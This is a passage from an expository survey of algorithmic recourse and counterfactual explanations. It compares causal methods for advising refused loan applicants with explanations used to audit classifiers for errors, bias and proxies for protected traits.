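An example from Plečko and colleagues shows why this definition matters. A classifier requires three out of four yes-or-no features, and a person has none of them but can acquire the first and fourth. The third never occurs without the first, and half of the people with the first also have it. Suppose an adviser looks at people who have the first and fourth features but, like her, lack the second and third. The classifier refuses all such people, so the action looks hopeless. But she lacks the third feature only because she lacks the first, so its absence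 now is no evidence of whether she would gain it. Her chance of acceptance after the action is one half. The adviser would find this by comparing her with everyone who has the first and fourth features and, like her, lacks the second, which her action cannot affect.

Karimi and colleagues tested both methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features, including education, income and savings. They wrote the true equations themselves, so they could check whether each recommendation worked. For comparison, they also estimated a single set of equations, using either linear regression or the more flexible kernel regression, and treated it as true. The table shows the share of recommendations that led to acceptance and, in brackets, the average size of the recommended changes as a percentage of the features' ranges.

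| How the method predicts effects | Linear classifier | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% (15.8) | 100% (11.0) | 100% (15.2) |
| One set of equations, linear regression | 19% (15.4) | 80% (11.0) | 94% (15.6) |
| One set of equations, kernel regression | 41% (15.6) | 87% (11.1) | 92% (15.1) |
| Many possible equations | 100% (18.0) | 100% (11.7) | 100% (16.3) |
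| Average effect on similar people | 94% (23.7) | 95% (12.0) | 100% (17.9) |

With the linear classifier, more than four fifths of the recommendations based on linear regression failed. A likely reason is that the action requiring the least effort stops right at the threshold, so even a slight overestimate of its effects leaves the person below it. Adding a margin raised the average effort required from 15.4 to 18.0 and made every recommendation work. The extra effort seems worthwhile for the applicant, who would otherwise act and get nothing for it.

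The method that averages over similar people recommends larger changes, because the action has to work for a whole group, but it still works when the assumption about noise is wrong. In a smaller simulation where the noise did not simply add to the effects of the causes, all of its recommendations succeeded, compared with 95 percent for the method based on many possible equations and 70 percent for kernel regression. But the researchers supplied the correct causal graph in all of these tests.

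### Applying again in different circumstances

A structural counterfactual keeps the person's unobserved factors as they were. That suits the question of what would have happened if she had earned more at the time, but some of those factors may have changed by the time she applies again. Karimi and colleagues noted this in 2020 and suggested that averaging over similar people may be more appropriate when the unobserved factors include circumstances that vary between applications. Plečko and colleagues focused on this problem in their 2026 paper.

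Their example is a student who fails an exam and can take it again two weeks later. Her mark is

mark = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep,

and she passes with a mark of at least 1. Office hours count as 1 if she went to the teaching assistants for help and 0 if she didn't. Ability, stress and sleep are unobserved, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The student did not go for help and got 0.

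If all the unobserved factors stay the same, as the structural counterfactual assumes, she is certain to fail if she ignores the advice and certain to pass if she goes to office hours, which will raise her mark to exactly 1. But only her ability is likely to stay the same. If her stress and sleep in the second fortnight are new draws from the same bell curves, going to office hours raises her chance of passing from about 29 percent to 50 percent.

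Plečko and colleagues also consider a case where students are, on average, one unit more stressed and sleep one unit less before the second exam. If she goes to office hours in that case, her chance is only about 14 percent, because the circumstances are worse and the effect of office hours is the same as before.

They therefore divide the unobserved factors into a part that stays fixed for each person and a part that is redrawn. If the new draws come from the same distribution as the old ones, ordinary data show how features would be distributed across people after an action, but not how closely a person's second result would follow her first. Plečko and colleagues describe this closeness with a number, τ (tau). At τ = 1, a person who did better than 70 percent of comparable people the first time will do so again, and at τ = 0 her first position does not help predict her second. Because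 τ can't be estimated from a single application per person, they suggest trying several values to see how much the advice depends on them.

They tried this on records of 10,459 people who had applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. They selected applicants who had been refused, had often paid late and were using more than half of their available credit, then simulated improving both behaviors. As τ fell from 1 to 0.7, the predictions after the improvement varied more. A lender that tells applicants only the most likely result would hide this uncertainty.

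A lender could estimate τ from paired records of the same people before and after they follow advice. These pairs would also help if circumstances tend to change in one direction, as when people do better on a standardised test simply because they have taken it before. In a simulation where everyone's position improved between applications, learning directly from such pairs gave more accurate predictions than assuming stable circumstances. But all the pairs come from people who were refused, because those who got the loan have no reason to follow advice. Plečko and colleagues had to simulate the pairs because the credit records contained none.

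(Even with perfect knowledge of the applicant's circumstances, the advice could still fail if the lender refits its model in the meantime.)

### When the direction of an arrow is unknown

All of these methods need a causal graph. Much recent work assumes one, including *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), which starts from a complete structural causal model and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future research. In the loan example, the arrow runs from salary to balance, but customer records alone might also fit the opposite direction. If the arrow were reversed, a $10,000 raise would add nothing to the balance and would bring the score only to $210,000.

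Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, study what to recommend in this situation. A causal graph implies which variables are independent of each other given the values of others. Under standard assumptions, data can rule out graphs that imply the wrong independencies, but often several graphs remain that imply the same ones and differ in the direction of some arrows. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them. In their example, a mortgage applicant's savings might reduce her debt, or her debt might prevent her from saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs, because neither value then depends on the direction of the arrow.

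The $5,000 deposit is similarly safe for the applicant with $25,000 in the bank. It closes the gap by itself if salary causes savings, and may more than close it if savings lead to a higher salary.

Sometimes no action is safe. Suppose a lender looked only at the bank balance and the applicant could change only her salary. If the arrow ran from balance to salary, no raise would help, so no recommendation could work under both graphs. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Insisting on safety can therefore leave a person without advice even when some action would work for her.

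They therefore compare two rules. The strict rule recommends an action only if it passes under every candidate graph. The relaxed rule weights each graph and requires the action to pass under graphs that make up a certain share of the total weight. For both rules, they fit many possible equations to each graph and leave a margin, as Karimi and colleagues did for a single graph.

The relaxed rule can give advice to more people but help fewer. In one simulation, Li and colleagues linked 20 variables in a chain, which left 20 possible graphs with equal weights. Of 1,000 refused people, the strict rule found an action for 341, and it worked for 251 of them. The relaxed rule, which required an action to pass under only 80 percent of the graphs, gave 436 people a recommendation, but it worked for only 184. All 436 recommendations had passed a second check against the fitted models. An action could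 pass despite failing under as many as four graphs, and one of those could be the true graph.

In a simulated loan study, the result depended more on which actions people could take. The direction of the arrows between education and income and between loan amount and duration was unknown, which gave four possible graphs. The strict rule found an action for 937 of 1,000 applicants when they could add to their savings directly, but for only 200 when they could not. Li and colleagues then also made the direction between income and savings uncertain, which doubled the number of graphs to eight. The strict rule still found an action for 922 applicants when they could add to their savings, but for only 19 when they could not. Requiring an action to pass under only half of the graphs raised the 19 to 202, and in this case the relaxed rule also produced more real successes.

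A lender that uses the relaxed rule has to choose the weights, and Li and colleagues warn that misleading weights can increase the number of recommendations while making them less reliable. They say each recommendation should come with the share of the total weight held by the graphs under which it works, and a list of the graphs under which it fails. Their methods assume that the true graph is among the candidates and that there are no hidden common causes. Both rules have to check every candidate graph, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain arrows.

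## Why an explanation for audit is not advice

A $10,000 raise would get the applicant her loan, but this is a misleading description of the lender's rule. Someone who checks the rule by changing only her salary will find that it requires a $25,000 increase.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) argue in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that auditing a model and advising a person are separate purposes, and that an explanation suited to one often does not suit the other.

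### The argument from purpose

An auditor wants to know whether a model meets some standard, such as fairness, and whether it behaves sensibly for people unlike those in the training data. König and colleagues also count finding faults in a model and contesting its decisions as audit. All of these tasks end in a judgement about the model, and a false explanation can lead to a wrong judgement. An audit explanation therefore has to be *faithful*, meaning true of the model.

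Advice has to be right about the model too, or following it would not lead to acceptance. But it also depends on the applicant's circumstances, which nobody could work out from the model alone. The lender's rule does not show that a raise leads to savings, and if it also used age, it would not show that people cannot get younger. König and colleagues add that the recommended changes should be possible to make together, and preferably few.

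König and colleagues conclude that audit explanations are more *complete*, meaning they convey more of what determines the decision. Recommendations are more *selective*, because they leave out true reasons that do not help the person act. König and colleagues do not consider this a defect, since it makes the recommendation more relevant to the person who receives it.

They restated the argument in their 2022 paper on improvement-focused causal recourse. There, König and colleagues call the first purpose contestability, and say it concerns whether a decision is correct by common-sense, moral or legal standards. They also describe recommendations as true to "the underlying process" rather than to the model. An adviser may therefore leave things out, but has no licence to be inaccurate. The claim that a $10,000 raise is enough has to be true of the applicant's finances. (They also want advice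 to make her more likely to repay, and not only to be accepted, which is a further requirement.)

An explanation can be faithful to a model without being complete. "You would have been approved with $5,000 more in the bank" is faithful to the lender's rule but leaves out salary. An auditor presumably needs a complete explanation because they don't yet know where the fault is, and any omitted feature might be the one that should not have counted. An adviser who has found an action that works can safely ignore the other features, as long as the action doesn't change them.

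### A bonus for living in region A

The two purposes can diverge widely. Suppose the lender also adds $25,000 to the score of anyone who lives in region A. The applicant lives elsewhere, so her score is still $200,000. She would have reached the threshold with $5,000 more in the bank, or with the same finances and an address in region A.

For an auditor, "Had you lived in region A, you would have been approved" is probably the most useful true statement about this refusal. It shows that the lender treats people with identical finances differently because of where they live, and that an address in region A counts the same as $5,000 in savings. The auditor can then ask what justifies this bonus, which could discriminate by race even if the lender doesn't record race. Huang and Grote mention ZIP codes in highly segregated areas as a well-known case of this.

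As advice, the statement may be useless. The applicant may have a job or children at school where she lives, and if she does move, moving costs money. Since the bonus takes her exactly to the threshold, she has nothing to spare. If the move takes $3,000 out of her savings, her new score is

75,000 + 5 × 22,000 + 25,000 = $210,000,

and the lender refuses her again. If people in region A repay more often only because of who happens to live there, moving will not make her a better borrower either. And if the bonus really is a form of racial discrimination, a lender that advised her to move would be asking her to get round its own wrongdoing at her expense.

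The deposit is much better advice, but it would be a poor basis for an audit. An applicant who is told only that she needs $5,000 more in the bank will think her savings were too low, even though the same savings would have been enough in region A.

A search for the closest input that would change a decision relies on a distance measure, which need not reflect what matters in an audit. Huang and Grote describe a model that rejects a job applicant called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that he should be able to contest the decision on the second ground, even though that change is not the smallest.

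Huang and Grote claim more generally that the features that give people grounds to contest a decision, such as race, gender and age, tend to be ones they cannot easily change, while advice can only use features they can change. A single counterfactual therefore cannot be relied on to serve both purposes. This seems right as a tendency, but the two groups overlap. Some people can move to region A, and a bank balance can matter for both purposes. "You would have been approved with $30,000 in the bank" is advice to someone who has $25,000 and evidence of a mistake to someone who already has $30,000.

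König and colleagues describe a case with no such overlap. The organisers of an event turn someone away because a model predicts a high risk of Covid. The model relies on the person's country of origin, which is associated with risk only through something that does affect risk, such as the type of vaccine. The advice might be to get vaccinated, which would lower the person's actual risk. But this would not reveal that their country of origin had counted against them, and someone from that country who had received a different vaccine would have good reason to complain. König and colleagues therefore suggest also telling people, for example, that their predicted risk would have been lower if they came from another country. The person can't act on this information, but they can use it to object to the decision.

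### Recommending as a problem of its own

In their survey, Karimi and colleagues made a similar distinction, between *contrastive explanations* and *consequential recommendations*, which answer the software engineer's two questions. They separate explanations from recommendations by how far back the causes of a prediction have to be traced, rather than by what people use them for. Both require tracing the prediction to the features, but a recommendation also has to account for what affects those features.

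On Karimi and colleagues' account, anyone who has a recommendation therefore also has an explanation. If a recommended $10,000 raise leads to a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000, then the lender would have accepted someone with that profile. But an explanation does not provide a recommendation, because the applicant cannot tell from the profile alone how to reach it. Karimi and colleagues therefore think that the main goal should be to recommend the action that takes the least effort, and that finding the nearest counterfactual is less important to the person.

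That may be so for someone who only wants the loan. But the explanation she gets with the recommendation is only one of many true ones, and it leaves out region A. Karimi and colleagues give an example of an explanation that no recommendation would supply. The US denies a visa to a Middle Eastern PhD student who wants to attend a conference. Comparing the student with applicants from other countries is realistic, since those with similar academic records may well get a visa. But the student cannot change their birthplace, so a method that searched only for possible actions would never make this comparison.

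Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, go further and argue that recourse is not an explanation problem, partly because explanations often provide no recourse. "If you were younger, then the loan would have been approved" may be a good explanation, but no one can act on it. They also cite work on a simplified model of criminal risk, in which race was often among the features whose change would have altered someone's risk category.

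Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also argue that recourse can fail to explain, a point they think people appreciate less. Advice about a minor factor may well work and still mislead the person about the decision, if the factor that mattered most was one they can't change. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien accept that the same counterfactual can sometimes explain a decision and help the person reverse it, but they deny that it helps because it explains.

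They draw here on Barocas and colleagues, who compared counterfactual advice with the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires lenders to give. These reasons are meant to inform applicants of what counted against them, on the grounds that they deserve to know, whether or not they can do anything about it. Barocas and colleagues point out that an adviser should pick out features that are easy to change, while someone stating the principal reasons may need to pick out those that are hard or impossible to change. A lender could measure perfectly how hard each feature is to change and still give the wrong explanation by favouring easy features when hard ones are needed, or the reverse.

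If recommendations are not explanations, they need a standard other than how well they help people understand the model. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien propose judging them by the *capability approach*, an ethical framework that the economist Amartya Sen first developed. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, not just the absence of a rule against it. People with the same resources can have different capabilities, for example because of a disability or discrimination. By this standard, a good recommendation is one that the person has a real opportunity to carry out.

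Suppose two refused applicants earn the same and both need $5,000 more in the bank to be approved. One lives rent-free with her parents, and the other pays for the care of a sick child. The change is equally large for both in the lender's data, but perhaps only the first can save that much. If so, the second does not have recourse by Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's standard, although the lender has told her something true about its model. The first has recourse even if she decides the loan isn't worth the trouble, because the standard only requires that she could follow the advice.

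Lenders rarely know this much about people's lives. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien therefore recommend offering several options that differ in the time and resources they require, but not so many that people struggle to choose. They note that only 16 of the 60 recourse algorithms in Karimi and colleagues' survey took variety into account. User studies are needed to determine the right number of options. An auditor doesn't need standards like these, because the fairness of the region A bonus doesn't depend on whether this applicant could afford to move.

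### Objections to the distinction

König and colleagues argue that recommending ways to game a model, which means getting accepted without any improvement in what the model tries to predict, is bad for everyone involved. They consider the objection that explanations should be as faithful to the model as possible, and so should also expose ways to game it. For example, a hospital that leaves cough drops out of its recommendations hides the fact that visitors can fool its model by treating their symptoms. They reply that if the hospital recommended cough drops, it would let infected visitors in, and the trick could stop working for people who relied on it once the hospital refitted the model. They would give audit explanations to anyone who asks, but guarantee acceptance only to people who follow advice that leads to real improvement.

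(They later added that gaming is not necessarily bad, and may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. Using a relative's address to get round an unfair regional bonus might be an example, though it might also be fraud.)

Supplying audit explanations on request answers the objection only for people who know they have something to ask about. An applicant who hears that she needs $5,000 more in the bank has no particular reason to wonder about regions. Huang and Grote observe that people who seek recourse assume that the decision was unproblematic and that the advice reflects how the model works. The lender may prefer that she doesn't find a fault, and it has a good deal of freedom in choosing what to tell her. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender explaining how to qualify for a loan has to pick an interest rate to explain, and could pick the one that earns it the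 most.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) that the trend towards recourse explanations invites abuse of this sort, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. Huang and Grote think that even this would not be enough for someone who wants to contest a decision. Even if race was not the main reason for a refusal, the person might have been accepted if they were of a different race. They would let people put their own questions to the model with help from a case worker, but would limit the number of questions, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information. The region A applicant would probably be better off receiving an audit explanation along with the advice, without having to ask.

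Another objection is that contesting a decision can be a way to get a better one. König and colleagues accept this, saying that they are describing a difference in focus and that the two purposes do not always diverge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats both contesting a decision and seeking recourse as ways for people to get the outcome they want. In this account, someone who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was right and tries to change the facts, such as whether she would repay, while someone who contests the decision maintains that it was wrong about the facts as they already are.

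Whether a successful challenge gets the applicant her loan depends on how the lender responds. Suppose she persuades the lender that the bonus for region A is unjustified. If the lender extends the bonus to everyone, her score rises to $225,000 and she gets the loan. If it abolishes the bonus, her score stays at $200,000 and she is still refused, while some applicants in region A lose their approval.

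Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if two very similar people ought to receive the same decision and the model treats them differently, it has made a mistake about one of them, but not necessarily about the person who is complaining. They conclude that a counterfactual explanation can reveal an error in a case close to hers without being sufficient grounds to overturn her refusal. Their argument concerns whether decisions fit the facts, and they deliberately leave discrimination aside. Huang and Grote apply a lower standard to discrimination. They think a person can have enough grounds to demand a review if changing only an inadmissible feature would have changed the outcome. So the explanation about region A may get the applicant's case reviewed, but she would still be wise to start saving the $5,000.

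The distinction might also matter less if lenders used different models. König and colleagues say that audit and recourse converge when a model can predict accurately from causes of the target alone, and they encourage lenders and others to collect data on those causes where they can. If living in region A has no effect on repayment, such a model would not use it. The hospital's model would not use symptoms either, because they are an effect of infection, so visitors would gain nothing by taking cough drops.

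This convergence looks incomplete, however. Suppose salary and savings both affect whether people repay, and the lender's model uses nothing else. The audit explanation would still be that the applicant needed $25,000 more salary with her balance unchanged, and an adviser should still tell her that a $10,000 raise is enough. A person may also be unable to change a cause, as when a patient's risk of disease increases with age. Using only causes mainly means that advice no longer has to leave out gameable features, because the model has none. It doesn't make the features independent of each other or give people more control over them. It may also make the model less accurate, because a feature like symptoms can be highly predictive without being a cause, as König and colleagues point out in their later paper.

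### Criteria for each purpose

The criteria below follow from the argument and the objections to it. The last row applies them to the applicant who lives outside region A.

| | Audit explanation | Recourse recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Does the model, or this decision, meet the relevant standard? | What can this person do to get a favourable decision later? |
| Starting assumption | The decision may be wrong | The decision stands |
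| What it must be true of | The model | The world in which the person acts, and the model that will judge the result |
| Effects of one feature on another | Excluded: change an entry and hold the rest fixed | Included |
| Features the person cannot change | Included, especially if they should not have counted | Never recommended as actions |
| Unusual inputs | Included, because they can reveal faults | Excluded, because the person is unlikely to reach them |
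| Ways to game the model | Disclosed | Not recommended |
| Cost to the person | Irrelevant to whether the explanation is good | Central, and different for each person |
| How much to include | Enough that no omission hides a fault | A few options that the person could really carry out |
| In the loan example | "Had you lived in region A, you would have been approved" | "Put another $5,000 in the bank" |

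## What an audit explanation must show

An auditor can check the statement about region A by changing the address in the application and rerunning the lender's model. If the output changes, the statement is true of the model. It can still mislead, because it leaves out the applicant's savings, which also counted against her, and it may not apply to other refused applicants. An audit therefore also needs explanations that cover features people cannot change and inputs that rarely occur, and enough explanations to describe the model's behaviour beyond a single case.

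### Checking an explanation against the model

*ExSum* (2022), a paper on using explanations of single predictions to understand the whole model, says the fundamental requirement of a counterfactual explanation is that the changed input must produce the wanted prediction. This is usually called *validity*, and checking it takes one run of the model, if the model still exists. Because lenders replace their models, Wachter and colleagues suggest computing counterfactuals at the time of each decision or archiving a copy of the model.

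A valid explanation can still include a change that does not affect the model's decision, such as Freiesleben's switch from female to male. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines counterfactual explanations as *irreducible*, meaning that making only some of the changes would not alter the decision. An auditor can test this by undoing the changes, separately and in combination. If a woman with the same finances would also get the loan, the auditor removes gender from the explanation.

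It is harder to check that a counterfactual is the closest one. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) note in *XAudit* that this can be computationally hard for some kinds of models. They suggest drawing random inputs closer to the original than the proposed counterfactual. If the model decides one of them differently from the original, the auditor takes it as the new candidate and repeats the process.

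Suppose the lender uses only salary and balance, and a search gets stuck and returns a $25,000 raise as the closest change. Using Euclidean distance, about 38 percent of the inputs within $25,000 of the application would be approved, so the auditor would soon find a closer change. If the search had returned the $5,000 deposit, which is also not quite the closest change, only about one in 600 of the closer inputs would be approved. With more features, the share would usually be even smaller.

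### Reading the rule off one counterfactual

In Euclidean distance, the Wachter-style counterfactual for this applicant adds $962 to her salary and $4,808 to her balance. The ratio of the changes is 1 to 5, the same as the ratio of the weights in the lender's rule. The ratios match because the inputs that score exactly $225,000 form a straight line, the shortest path to that line is perpendicular to it, and the weights give the perpendicular direction.

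An auditor who knew only that the score was a weighted sum could therefore work out that a dollar in the bank counts five times as much as a dollar of salary. The counterfactual also lies on the line, so the auditor can calculate the threshold as 75,962 + 5 × 29,808, or $225,000 after rounding. The auditor can thus recover the whole rule, except for the units of the score, from one explanation.

For the same applicant, Karimi and colleagues' causal answer is a $10,000 raise, which leads to $3,000 more in savings. The table shows what an auditor would conclude by reading the weights off each answer in the same way.

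| Answer | Change in salary | Change in balance | Apparent worth of a dollar in the bank, in dollars of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest in Euclidean distance | +$962 | +$4,808 | 5 |
| Closest in L1 distance | none | +$5,000 | salary appears not to count |
| Causal recourse | +$10,000 | +$3,000 | 0.30 |

The 0.30 in the last row is the share of their salary that home-seekers save. It would stay the same if the lender gave the bank balance ten times as much weight, because the lender's rule affects only how large a raise the applicant needs. The causal answer is good advice because it combines the model with facts about the world, but an auditor cannot separate the two without knowing the savings rate.

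The L1 answer is true of the model and contains no facts about savings habits, but it doesn't show that salary matters. Its sparseness helps applicants but makes it less useful for learning the model's rule. Dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation before computing the Euclidean distance preserves more information about the rule. Each change is then proportional to the feature's weight times the square of its standard deviation, so an auditor who knows the standard deviations can still recover the weights.

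### How many questions an auditor has to ask

Yadav and colleagues turned this observation into a general result. In their set-up, the owner of a model keeps it confidential but returns its output and an explanation for each input an auditor sends. The auditor knows what kind of model it is and wants to find out whether it is *sensitive* to a particular feature, meaning that changing this feature alone would change the output for at least some inputs.

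Without explanations, the auditor can pick applicants at random, change the feature and see whether the decision changes. The bonus for region A changes the decision only for applicants whose finances alone score at least $200,000 but less than $225,000. If 4 percent of applicants are in this range, testing 74 of them gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 1,000 is in the range, the auditor needs to test about 3,000 for the same chance.

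With counterfactual explanations, an auditor needs only one query to test whether a linear classifier is sensitive to a given feature, however many features it has. The auditor sends one input and checks whether that feature differs in the closest counterfactual. If it does, the feature has a nonzero weight, so the model is sensitive to it.

The result relies on Euclidean distance and on features that can take any value, but region is a yes-or-no feature. Without rescaling, moving to region A counts as a change of 1, the same as one dollar, so the closest counterfactual for the applicant would change only her region. An auditor who applied the one-query test would conclude that the lender ignores salary and savings.

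Other kinds of explanation helped less. An *anchor* is a range of inputs around the original within which the model's output stays the same. In the worst case, an auditor with anchors needs about as many queries as one who learns the classifier without explanations, and that number grows with the number of features. But on census data about income, typical anchors let the auditor estimate the classifier's weights more accurately with less than half as many queries.

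A decision tree reaches an output through a series of questions about the features, and the explanation was the path an input took through the tree. In the worst case, the audit needs roughly one query for every question in the tree. Yadav and colleagues ran the audit 1,000 times on each of several trees and compared the average with random testing. They audited for gender in the income and credit data, and for the type of wilderness area in data about forests.

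| Data and depth of tree | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that use the feature | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Income, 15 | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit, 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |
| Forests, 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |

These are large savings, but the experiment did not test counterfactuals on trees, and none of the guarantees that use explanations covers neural networks. A neural network's boundary can bend, so a person's closest counterfactual shows the boundary's direction only near that person, and someone elsewhere in the data may be near a different part of it.

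### Features and inputs outside anyone's reach

The simplest way to test whether a model relies directly on race, gender or age is to change only that input and run the model again. Greene and colleagues cite a matching definition of discrimination, under which a classifier discriminates if it treats two people differently when they differ only in gender or some other irrelevant characteristic. They mention a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped after discovering that it was biased against women. They argue that counterfactual explanations of the tool's decisions could have revealed the bias if gender, or words associated with women, had often appeared in them.

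Wachter and colleagues discuss a different standard, *counterfactual fairness*, which comes from Kusner and colleagues. A decision meets this standard if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another race or sex. The test uses a causal model to work out which of the person's other features would have differed too. A model that passes the simple test can still fail this one. Wachter and colleagues also point out that even a clear dependence on race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, since it may be justified.

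Unusual inputs also matter in an audit. The lender's rule approves someone with no salary and $45,000 in the bank, because 5 × 45,000 = 225,000. Few home loan applicants have this profile, so a search limited to realistic applicants might never find it. But the lender would presumably want to know that its rule would grant a loan to someone with no income to repay it from.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) warns that plausible explanations may be misleading if the model is highly susceptible to implausible ones. It proposes a search that returns plausible counterfactuals only when the model has learned plausible patterns. For one ensemble of neural networks, the results remained very implausible, which seemed to reflect accurately what the networks had learned. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes how the model learns, to make its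 counterfactuals more plausible and the model harder to attack. If this works, it removes some of the model's faults, whereas restricting the search to plausible counterfactuals only keeps those faults out of the explanation.

People still have to understand what an odd input shows. *ExSum* gives the example of counterfactual texts with random typing errors, which are implausible but useful if readers know the errors are deliberate.

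### Finding a mistake in one person's record

A counterfactual explanation can narrow down which data to check for errors, but Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that it may name data that are correct and that the person cannot change, even though other data could be amended. Suppose a clerk typed an applicant's salary as $75,000 when it was $100,000. If the explanation mentioned only that her savings were $5,000 too low, she would check her bank statements and find no error.

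A more helpful explanation would list each feature value that would have changed the decision on its own. For this applicant, those values are a salary of $100,000, a balance of $30,000 and an address in region A. She can then compare each with her own documents.

Even this list can miss errors that change the decision only when they are corrected together. If her salary was really $85,000 and her balance $28,000, correcting either entry alone would leave her below the threshold, but correcting both would bring her score to exactly $225,000. The lender should therefore correct every mistake she finds and run the model again, whether or not it appeared in an explanation.

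### Which counterfactuals the auditor happens to see

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that there can be several valid counterfactuals for the same model and person, whether they come from one method or several. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), experiments have found that even very similar methods return significantly different counterfactuals.

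The explanations vary partly because the search for them can start from different points. Wachter and colleagues suggest using the results from different starting points as a varied set of explanations. Such a set is useful, but it isn't a representative sample of the ways to change the decision. A feature may appear in most of the explanations because most of the starting points led to changes in that feature. An auditor who counts how often race appears should therefore repeat the count with other starting points and, if possible, another search method.

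An auditor also cannot learn how common a problem is from more explanations of one case. The region A applicant would have been approved with a different address, but an applicant with a score of $150,000 would be refused in either region. Region alone therefore does not explain the second refusal, although the same model with the same bonus made both decisions. To find out how many people the bonus affects, the auditor has to change the address for a large sample of applicants and count the decisions that change.

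### Comparing what different groups would have to do

Two groups can have the same approval rate even though refused applicants in one need much more money to be approved than those in the other. Suppose the lender approves half of each group, and the refused applicants all score $220,000 in the first group and $175,000 in the second. Those in the first group each need another $1,000 in the bank to be approved, and those in the second each need another $10,000. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, includes equal costs of recourse and equal access to it among the standards researchers use to assess fairness.

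This comparison uses recourse as evidence for an audit, so the auditor has to decide which effects to count. Take two applicants with the same salary and balance, from groups that save 30 percent and 10 percent of any extra pay. If the auditor holds savings fixed, both need a raise of $25,000, and the model treats them alike. Once savings respond, the raise they need is

25,000 / (1 + 5 × savings rate),

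which is $10,000 for the first applicant and about $16,700 for the second. The second applicant does face a higher hurdle, but the difference comes from how much people save. An auditor who reports only the causal figures might wrongly blame the rule for treating the groups' finances differently, and one who reports only the $25,000 would miss that the rule is harder on one group in practice. It seems best to report both.

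Comparing the reasons for decisions can reveal differences that don't appear in approval rates. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), Popoola and Sheppard imagine two applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but the explanations show that debt counted more heavily against one and income counted more in favour of the other. To find such differences in credit decisions, they propose matching people of similar merit from different groups and comparing their explanations. This method doesn't need a causal graph, but someone has to decide which features count as merit. According to the paper, existing counterfactual methods focus on recourse rather than on auditing fairness.

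### Summaries for a whole population

Hundreds of separate explanations are hard to read, so *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduces AReS, a method that summarises them as a set of rules. Each rule describes a subgroup, a condition that its members meet and a change that would give them a favourable prediction. AReS looks for a small number of short rules that succeed in changing the prediction, cover many people and require only small, easy changes. A manager can have the rules split by a feature such as race or foreign-worker status.

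Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS on records of 7,214 criminal defendants, 1,000 German loan applicants and 18,876 people in bail proceedings. With a three-layer neural network, the recommended changes led to a favourable prediction for 99, 78 and 97 percent, respectively, of the people who had received unfavourable ones. The results were less consistent with random forests, where the changes worked for only 40 percent on the loan data. A summary that is wrong for most of the people it describes is a poor basis for an audit. Rawal and Lakkaraju propose printing each rule's accuracy next to it.

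A user study tested whether AReS summaries help people spot bias. The study used a model that required members of one racial group to change twice as many features as others to get a favourable decision. The 21 participants saw either an AReS summary or averages of individual explanations. With AReS, 90 percent recognised the bias and 70 percent described it correctly. With the averages, 20 percent recognised it and none described it correctly.

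The test favoured AReS because the biased model was a set of rules in the same format as the summary. In a follow-up with 36 more people, the advantage was smaller for a neural network, where 89 percent detected the bias with AReS and 44 percent with the averages. For a logistic regression, 89 percent detected it with either method. Summaries therefore seem to help most when the model is complicated. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that summaries can also hide a real bias, especially against small groups, or suggest one that does not exist. They recommend running the method several times with different settings and investigating suspicious results rather than treating them as proof.

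### Models that never see the protected attribute

Many lenders leave race and gender out of their data. The simple test then finds nothing because there is no race or gender entry to change. But other features, such as an address in a segregated area, can carry much of the same information. These features are called *proxies*.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how to use a second classifier to look for proxies for protected traits such as gender. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to Anna, a young researcher, without knowing her gender. A search changes her income, the length of her work contract and her regular transactions until the bank's model approves her. The second classifier, which predicts gender from the same data, classifies the original Anna as a woman and the approved version as a man.

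The researchers tried this with ten kinds of model, three of them designed to reduce bias. For each person in the test data with an unfavourable prediction, they generated 100 counterfactuals and counted how many the second classifier assigned to the other group. In one dataset of 45,222 people, the models predicted whether each person earned at least $50,000. For the seven ordinary models, the share of counterfactuals that switched group was 67 to 74 percentage points higher for women than for men. In census data on violent crime, the same gap between white people and other racial groups was 70 to 82 points.

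Removing the features most closely correlated with gender, age, race or marital status from the income data left only six. The second classifier still guessed gender correctly 74 percent of the time, compared with about 68 percent for always guessing "male". The gap now ranged from 18 to 92 points, depending on the model. In a smaller set of German credit data, the second classifier did no better than always guessing "male", so the gaps there are weak evidence.

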